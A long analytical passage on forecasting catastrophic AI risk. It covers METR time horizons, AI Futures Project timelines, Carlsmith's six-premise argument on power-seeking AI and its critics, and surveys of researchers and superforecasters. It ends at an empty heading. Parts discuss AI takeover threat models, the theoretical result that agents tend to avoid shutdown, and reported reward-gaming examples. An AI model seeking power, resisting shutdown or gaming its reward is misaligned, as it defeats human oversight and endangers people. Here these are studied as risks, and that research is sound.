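METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models many tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) reported that its original data showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold growth each year. Growth has since sped up, and by April 2026 forecasters who rely on the measure put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. A doubling every 4 months multiplies the horizon by 8 each year.

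The measure is less reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

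The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the best models stood at 161 in August 2026 and were gaining about 15 points a year. Progress at Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, seems to have been faster. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the yearly gain on Anthropic's own version of the index rose from about 15 points before October 2025 to about 29 afterwards. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

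That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure for all developers together was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

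Training compute is easier to measure than capability, but it has become a worse guide to how capable a model is. Better software and longer computation when a model is used can both improve results without a larger training run. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines capability. METR concluded that a change in the growth of training compute could not explain Anthropic's acceleration, although the supporting evidence is redacted.

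### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its forecasts on these trends. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might automate AI research and then surpass humans. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025, the group replaced the equations behind the scenario with its *AI Futures Model*.

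The new model follows AI research through three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, a system that can replace a leading company's whole programming staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. In the third stage, AI systems improve their successors without human help. Progress at every stage depends on both labour and compute for experiments, so a company with unlimited AI programmers would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

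How explosive the third stage is depends on b, the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months with b = 0.7 and 13 years with b = 1.2. In December 2025 the median b was 1.2 if only research taste improved, but b was below 1 in 38 percent of simulations and below 0.7 in 17 percent. Progress in the full model is faster than in these calculations because compute also grows and coding improves.

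In August 2026 the group added a simpler way to date the Automated Coder. It starts from coding uplift U, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that U − 1 doubles every d months. The time until uplift reaches the level U* of an Automated Coder is then

t = d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were U = 2, U* = 20 and d = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The estimate of U is the weakest of the three. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey. Setting U to 1.04 instead of 2 moves the date to 2030.

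### Forecasts that moved both ways

The group initially moved its forecasts later. With median settings, the equations behind *AI 2027* had put a superhuman coder, a milestone close to the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation. The old equations had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Changes to estimated parameters, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments each added about a year. The group acknowledged that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

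Then the forecasts moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave three reasons for the first change: new models had done well on METR's tasks, the time horizon was doubling faster than expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. The table shows the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

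| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, so the real change since August is larger than the dates suggest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute the change mainly to METR's report on Anthropic. They calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Adding 80 percent of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate to 1 gives about the same figure. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent.

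The group then reran the model and kept only the simulations that matched the speedup of 1.7. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May makes the forecast later. Filtering this way is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but the forecast then depends on rare runs of a model whose prediction had just been badly wrong, and the group has not worked out why it was wrong.

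Simpler extrapolations, which rely less on the model, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, though several of the methods use data from Anthropic. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup between 1.3 and 3, and if AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed, its contribution could be between 1.24 and 2.6. A figure near the bottom of that range would have fit the model much better.

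Most other forecasters also expected slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it, by a little. These results are a good reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, but they don't show that any model has the right equations.

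### The missing sensitivity parameter

Suppose that one of these models did predict capability accurately. A risk modeller would still need to know how much more dangerous the world becomes as capability rises. One way to break the problem down is

rise in hazard per doubling of compute = (index points per doubling) × (rise in hazard per index point)

Forecasters can estimate the first factor. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch index, so each doubling also adds a fixed number. Nobody has measured the second factor.

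Climate sensitivity connects carbon dioxide and temperature, which scientists can measure separately in physical units. The Epoch index is a statistical summary of test scores. Its zero point is set by convention, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80, let alone twice the danger.

An index with an arbitrary scale can still be useful. Celsius also has an arbitrary zero, and the AI Futures Project has linked the Epoch index to money by finding that the leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. It could fit that curve because it had revenue data at many levels of the index. No such record exists for catastrophe. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year at today's score. After another 30 points, it will be 0.4 percent if it doubles every 15 points, but 10 percent if it rises tenfold every 15 points, as revenue has. The lack of a catastrophe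 so far is compatible with both curves.

There may be no single curve relating AI capability to risk. A doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emitted it, but the hazard from an AI system of a given ability depends on what the system tends to do, who can use it, what safeguards its developer has built and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Two companies could therefore release models with identical capability scores and create very different risks.

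### Time horizons and danger thresholds as substitutes

Time horizons are probably the best available substitute for a unit of danger. They are measured in hours of skilled human work, so a doubling has a clear meaning. If specialists judged that a serious cyberattack takes a skilled team six months, forecasters could estimate when AI systems will be able to do that much work.

Exponential growth also makes the forecast date less sensitive to mistakes about the required horizon. Kokotajlo wondered in December 2025 whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years. A 100-year horizon is 1,200 times as long as a one-month horizon, but if the horizon doubles every 4 months, AI reaches 100 years only about three and a half years after it reaches one month.

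A difference of a few years matters a great deal when estimating hazard, though, and the horizon leaves out much of what a risk modeller needs. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with a checkable answer, while a real attack may depend on laboratory work, secrecy or good judgement. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50 percent success but only about one hour at 80 percent. An attacker who can try again after each failure may need only the lower rate, since ten independent attempts at 50 percent almost guarantee a success. But if a plan has ten steps that must all work the first time, even 80 percent reliability at each step gives only an 11 percent chance overall. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) still listed the relationship between test scores and real-world capabilities as something METR needed to understand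 better.

Thresholds for dangerous capabilities avoid some of these problems. A developer or regulator names a particular ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. The test concerns the harm directly, so nobody has to infer the danger from a general score. Research automation can also serve as a threshold, and the AI Futures Project tries to define it with milestones based on what a company would do with its staff instead of on a score.

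A threshold does not measure how much the risk rises when AI crosses it. A model just below the threshold may be nearly as dangerous as one just above, and crossing it could raise the yearly risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points or by 10. Forecasters can estimate when AI will cross the threshold, but they need a separate estimate of the harm that follows.

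## Breaking takeover risk into premises and multiplying

One way to estimate that harm is to list everything that would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems take power from humanity because their objectives conflict with ours. Carlsmith wrote the report as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Both critics and supporters of the argument still use his version.

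### Six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) and makes six claims about what will happen by 2070.

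1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65 percent. This was his own forecast, based partly on research by colleagues.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80 percent. Planning seems useful for many jobs, though collections of specialised tools might do those jobs instead.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent. Developers train systems to behave well on measurable tests, which gives them little direct control over a system's objectives. But he also expected testing to catch many problems.
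4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent. Less careful developers may press ahead and pull others along, unless smaller accidents provoke a response first.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 percent. A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from losing control of the world.
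6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, which he defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation: 95 percent.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Writing P(2 | 1) for the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, the rule is

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

and the calculation is

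0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5 percent. The rule is exact and does not require the premises to be independent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

Modest changes to the inputs have a large combined effect. Lowering the probability of every premise by ten percentage points gives a total of 1.6 percent. Raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100 percent, gives 12.7 percent, about eight times as much. Few people could defend a difference of ten points on any one premise. A ten-point change has the most effect on premises with low probabilities. Raising the third from 40 to 50 percent lifts the total from 5.1 to 6.4 percent, while lowering the sixth from 95 to 85 percent only reduces it to 4.6 percent. Carlsmith's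 own low and high values for all six premises gave results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

He published numbers anyway because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would make it harder for people to say where they disagreed. Stating premises with numbers did make it easier. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, matches his premises to narrower claims that researchers can investigate separately, such as the claim that an AI system knows whether it is in training or in use.

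### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

Twelve outside reviewers gave their own probabilities. Their totals ranged from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to at least 77 percent (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), with a median a little under 3 percent. Soares explains his figure in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3 percent and then revised it to about 4.

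The reviewers disagreed about nearly every premise. One gave the first a probability of 10 percent and another gave it more than 99 percent. For the third, which concerns how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment), estimates ranged from 0.1 percent to 95 percent.

Open Philanthropy then recommended a $231,000 contract for the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, answered the questions on their own in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could update their answers in May 2023. The table gives the median answers.

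| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficult | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
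| Overall probability they gave | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, against his 25 percent. The largest difference is on the fifth premise, disempowerment, where his figure is eight times theirs. His figures for the fourth and sixth are each about 2.5 times theirs. So the superforecasters found it fairly likely that people would build dangerous systems, but they expected people to contain them.

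The answers to the sixth premise are harder to interpret. Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends partly on a person's values and partly on what they expect the AI systems to do with their power. One of the earlier reviewers gave the premise only 50 percent because the systems' values might be nearly right, or even better than ours. In September 2022 the superforecasters' answers ranged from 0.1 percent to 100 percent. More evidence about the technology would settle only part of that disagreement because some of it is about values, as with disagreement over the discount rate in climate models.

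The last two rows of the table also differ, because multiplying the median answers for each premise doesn't generally give the median of people's individual products. Suppose three people judge two premises, giving 10 and 90 percent, 90 and 10 percent, and 50 and 50 percent. The median for each premise is 50 percent, so the product of the medians is 25 percent, but the three people's own products are 9, 9 and 25 percent, with a median of 9 percent. Some individual answers were also hard to reconcile. One forecaster's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.4 percent, but the same person put the overall probability at 15 percent. That forecaster may have been counting other routes to disaster, or may not have treated the six answers as conditional.

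Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. He said their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much weight to give forecasters on questions so far ahead, where their record is less proven. The second is a fair reason to be equally cautious about their 1 percent estimate and his own 5 percent.

### Why long chains give low numbers

Soares thinks the method pushes estimates down. People who try to sound reasonably uncertain about every step give each one something like 50 percent. Whatever the subject, a chain of n steps then comes to about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between those two figures, and Soares worries that it reflects the number of steps more than the evidence.

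His own answers show the effect. For a three-premise version of the argument, he gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. When he quickly estimated all six premises, the product fell to 69 percent, although his opinion had not changed.

Carlsmith had anticipated this objection and tried a three-premise version himself, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. It also came to about 5 percent. This is only mildly reassuring, because he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also notes that a shorter argument can obscure how many things have to go wrong. In his replies to Soares, he adds that some predictions do have many parts, such as someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning. The right number of steps depends on the subject, and he thinks three is close to the minimum here: advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be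 a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

A vivid takeover story can seem more likely than any one of its premises. Splitting the story into premises corrects that mistake, but only if people are willing to give later premises very high probabilities when the earlier ones justify them.

Estimating the probability of each premise given the earlier ones is hardest when the premises share a cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to handle AI competently or incompetently. Each of three premises has a 90 percent chance of being true if the world is incompetent and a 10 percent chance if it is competent. Each premise then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5 percent. But the real chance that all three are true is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5 percent. A forecaster who estimated each premise given the earlier ones would use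 50, 82 and 89 percent and get the right answer, but would have to notice that each premise that comes true is evidence that the world is incompetent.

Soares argues that any future in which the first few premises come true probably has such a force behind it. Carlsmith agreed that rapid AI progress or general incompetence could be such a force. He was considering raising his figure for premise 5, because a world that lets AI do a trillion dollars of damage may also fail to stop it. But he saw no reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond.

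### Routes outside the chain

A catastrophe can also happen when one of the premises is false, so the full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises) + P(catastrophe with at least one premise false)

Carlsmith's 5 percent covers only the first part. In the second, a developer might, for example, deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer, would add much more. His probabilities for the premises multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. Eli Lifland's multiply to 30 percent, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40 percent. That broader category includes human misuse of AI, which Carlsmith deliberately left out.

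Lifland also objected that the premises lead readers to ask how likely one system, or one group of systems, is to disempower humanity. He would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. The difference matters when there are many developers. If ten of them each have an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state is important but thought that asking about good futures in general would bring in too many unrelated risks.

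Soares reverses the argument by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival instead of those for disaster. He supposes that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent and the chance of disaster is 77.5 percent. He offers these numbers as an illustration and doesn't endorse them. A person who sounds cautious can therefore get a high or a low risk, depending on whether survival or disaster is the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

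Carlsmith replies that this version is weak because it assumes survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research community and an easy problem. The survival chain leaves out those routes to safety, and his own chain leaves out some routes to disaster. Anyone who uses the method should therefore build both chains and explain why their answers differ.

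Some later work adds routes together explicitly. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the formula

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Two routes have the same first two steps. The second route includes only cases in which the first route's third step doesn't happen, so no case is counted twice. If all four probabilities were 50 percent, the first route would have a probability of 12.5 percent, and the two routes together would have a probability of 18.8 percent.

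### How well supported is power-seeking?

Soares and Lifland think 5 percent is too low, but Thorstad thinks it is much too high, mainly because he sees little support for the claim that AI systems will seek power on the scale required. The usual argument for that claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue it.

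Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that this conflates three claims: that power may be useful for many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each claim goes beyond the one before it, and the third is much stronger than the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

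Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, considers the reward functions, or rules for scoring behaviour, that an agent might have. For most of these functions, in a technical sense of "most", the agent does best by keeping its options open, which usually includes avoiding being shut down. Thorstad objects that keeping options open falls well short of taking over the world. The theorem also assumes almost nothing about the people who design the system, although designers don't pick reward functions at random. Such models also describe agents that are intelligent enough to defeat humanity but can't understand the reasons not to.

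In a newer paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he challenges the informal evidence. Researchers have collected many examples of AI systems that learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but gathered keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already dated by then, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

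That test is weak evidence, because a model can explain in conversation why a plan is wrong and still behave differently during a long task. Carlsmith's third premise is also about systems that look acceptable before deployment, and Thorstad himself distinguishes between understanding morality and being motivated by it. His stronger argument is that the examples of misalignment are small and that nobody has shown they will grow into attempts to take over the world.

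But a claim can be poorly supported without being very unlikely. Cutting the probability of the third premise alone from 40 to 10 percent reduces Carlsmith's total to 1.3 percent. Thorstad reached 0.00002 percent by giving that premise 0.1 percent and disempowerment 0.5 percent. To justify that much confidence, he needs more than gaps in the case for power-seeking; he needs positive reasons to expect that developers will avoid severe misalignment and that people will contain whatever goes wrong.

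### Graphs instead of chains

A chain of premises is the simplest way to model how a disaster could happen, and several groups have built more detailed models. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, which works backwards from the disaster and combines causes with "and" and "or". The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) mapped a larger set of disputed questions about AI and how the answers depend on one another. Graphs like these can include several routes to disaster and causes that affect many steps at once, which addresses two of the objections to Carlsmith's chain.

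They also need far more numbers. If an event depends on five yes-or-no causes that can interact in any way, the modeller may have to supply 32 probabilities for that event alone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers in them, and that most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative. A more detailed graph shows the disagreement about structure but cannot resolve it.

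Researchers still use simple chains of conditions. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) breaks a sudden AI catastrophe into six conditions. It defines threshold levels for intelligence, knowledge and control, and separates transitions that take minutes to weeks from ones that take months or years. Those thresholds and speeds bring it somewhat closer to a model in which capability changes over time.

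*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 8 October 2026) goes furthest in separating routes and outcomes. It covers misaligned AI, harmful human use, failures inside organisations and competition between developers. It treats human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as different outcomes, each of which needs its own explanation. For example, a disaster that kills most people leads to extinction only if the survivors also fail to recover.

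The probability formulas in the paper are identities, which means that they are true whatever numbers go into them. The chance of an existential outcome following a disaster, for instance, equals the chance of the disaster times the chance that recovery then fails. An identity of this kind helps people avoid skipping a step, but it contains no information about how likely any step is. Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately give no estimate of the probability of extinction. They also define a gap between capability and control,

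G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control is the ability of people and institutions to understand and restrain them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. But the authors acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can yet calculate the difference, and a wider gap doesn't by itself mean that control is inadequate.

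### Is a decomposition a damage function?

Carlsmith's calculation gives one probability for one date, unlike the damage function in DICE, which gives a loss for any temperature a modeller puts in. The level of AI progress appears only in the first premise, as a threshold that the world either crosses or doesn't. The calculation has no variable for how far beyond the threshold AI gets, how quickly it gets there or how much safety work people do, so a government could not use the six numbers to work out how much a two-year delay would reduce the risk.

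Even updating the estimate is difficult. The AI Futures Project now thinks that AI able to match the best human AI researchers is likely to arrive in 2027, so 65 percent for APS systems by 2070 looks low. If the first premise were certain, the total would rise from 5.1 to 7.9 percent, provided the other five probabilities stayed the same when AI arrived decades earlier than expected. But Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if advanced AI came after 2070. The later premises therefore probably depend on the arrival date, and Carlsmith's figures are a kind of average over the dates he considered plausible in 2021.

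The number also gives little information about the hazard rate. A 7.9 percent risk is a hazard of about 0.41 percent a year if spread evenly over 20 years, or about 0.21 percent a year over 40. Someone deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know which rate is closer to the truth, and whether the hazard rises as AI improves.

To turn the chain into a damage function, a modeller would have to make its later probabilities depend on capability c and safety work s. For systems that companies have already built, this gives

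P(catastrophe | c, s) = p₃(c, s) × p₄(c, s) × p₅(c, s) × p₆(c, s)

The table shows what such a function might look like for a fixed amount of safety work over a fixed period, such as ten years. The middle row uses Carlsmith's figures, and the other two are invented.

| Capability | Alignment difficult | Damage above $1 trillion | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
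| Lower | 30% | 50% | 5% | 95% | 0.7% |
| Middle | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 9.9% |
| Higher | 50% | 80% | 80% | 95% | 30% |

A modeller could use a table like this to look up the risk in each period of a capability forecast and compare a fast path with a slow one. Most of the increase in this example comes from the disempowerment premise, which also accounts for most of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

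The superforecasters' answers to extra questions come closest to real data of this kind. By May 2023, they put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, at 12 percent by 2043, 40 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. If AGI existed by 2070, they gave a 6 percent chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Dividing their 1 percent for Carlsmith's scenario by their 80 percent for APS systems gives a risk of only about 1.3 percent by 2070 if such systems are feasible.

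Carlsmith had said that his own estimate would be higher for a later date or more advanced systems, and the superforecasters' answers fit that pattern. But the two questions differ in the kind of AI, the deadline and the routes to disaster they cover, so nobody can tell how much of the increase from 1.3 to 6 percent comes from assuming more capable AI.

A better survey would ask the same people about the same outcome over the same number of years, and vary only the level of capability and the amount of safety work. It would need to describe each level of capability clearly enough for forecasters to picture it. With four premises, five levels of capability and three levels of safety work, each forecaster would have to estimate 60 probabilities. A modeller could ask for fewer by assuming that the probability of each premise follows a smooth curve as capability rises, but would then have to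 defend the shape of those curves with no more evidence than climate economists have for the damage at 6°C of warming.

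## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

Another approach is to ask people directly for the overall probability of catastrophe instead of estimating each premise, as Pindyck did for climate extremes. Some groups send out a single questionnaire. Others use a longer, structured elicitation, in which people explain their probability estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. The medians range from under half a percent to 25 percent. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from differences in who answered and what they were asked.

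### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest published round, from October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent.

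Each respondent got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause and the deadline.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
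| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high, as in 2022. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, and the gap between the means is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to picture.

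Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50 percent point for tasks 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

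The most extreme wording effect comes from a different sample, college graduates whom Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about the risk of extinction from AI. Some were given examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Their answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. In the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts doubts that this effect explains the researchers' 5 percent, because a person who really means 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right, but it doesn't show which format gives more accurate answers, and nobody has a way to check.

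### Who chooses to answer

Only 15 percent of the researchers invited responded, so the results could be heavily biased. If all those who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. AI Impacts tried to prevent such bias by offering $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction".

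Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent, the same as the whole sample. This is the most convincing evidence that worried enthusiasts are not producing the overall figure. But it also means that many of the answers come from people who, by their own account, have barely considered the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9 percent for those who had thought about the subject a lot, but that figure is not necessarily more reliable, because people who already worry about a danger may think about it more.

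A self-selected audience gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard a version of the first AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event began was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean. Selection very likely explains most of the difference, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and more than two years had passed since the researchers' survey.

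AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and in October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. Neither result estimates the probability of catastrophe, and the comparison between them is only suggestive because the surveys differ in wording and sample.

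### The persuasion tournament

If people disagree because they have heard different arguments, discussion should reduce their disagreement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

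The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced results in which the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The two groups were closer on the chance of any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, with medians of 20 percent and 9 percent. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, few participants changed their views during the tournament, and those who were better at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower risks. Their accuracy suggests that they understood the other side's views, but it is not evidence about AI.

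The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Their joint task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

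Neither group moved far towards the other. By their own estimates, one of the best cruxes they found would narrow their 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. So the groups mostly don't disagree about what will happen in the next few years, and a few more years of evidence may leave them nearly as far apart. They were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. Part of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon serious harm could come, though the thousand-year question also counts milder outcomes.

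### How the short-run forecasts turned out

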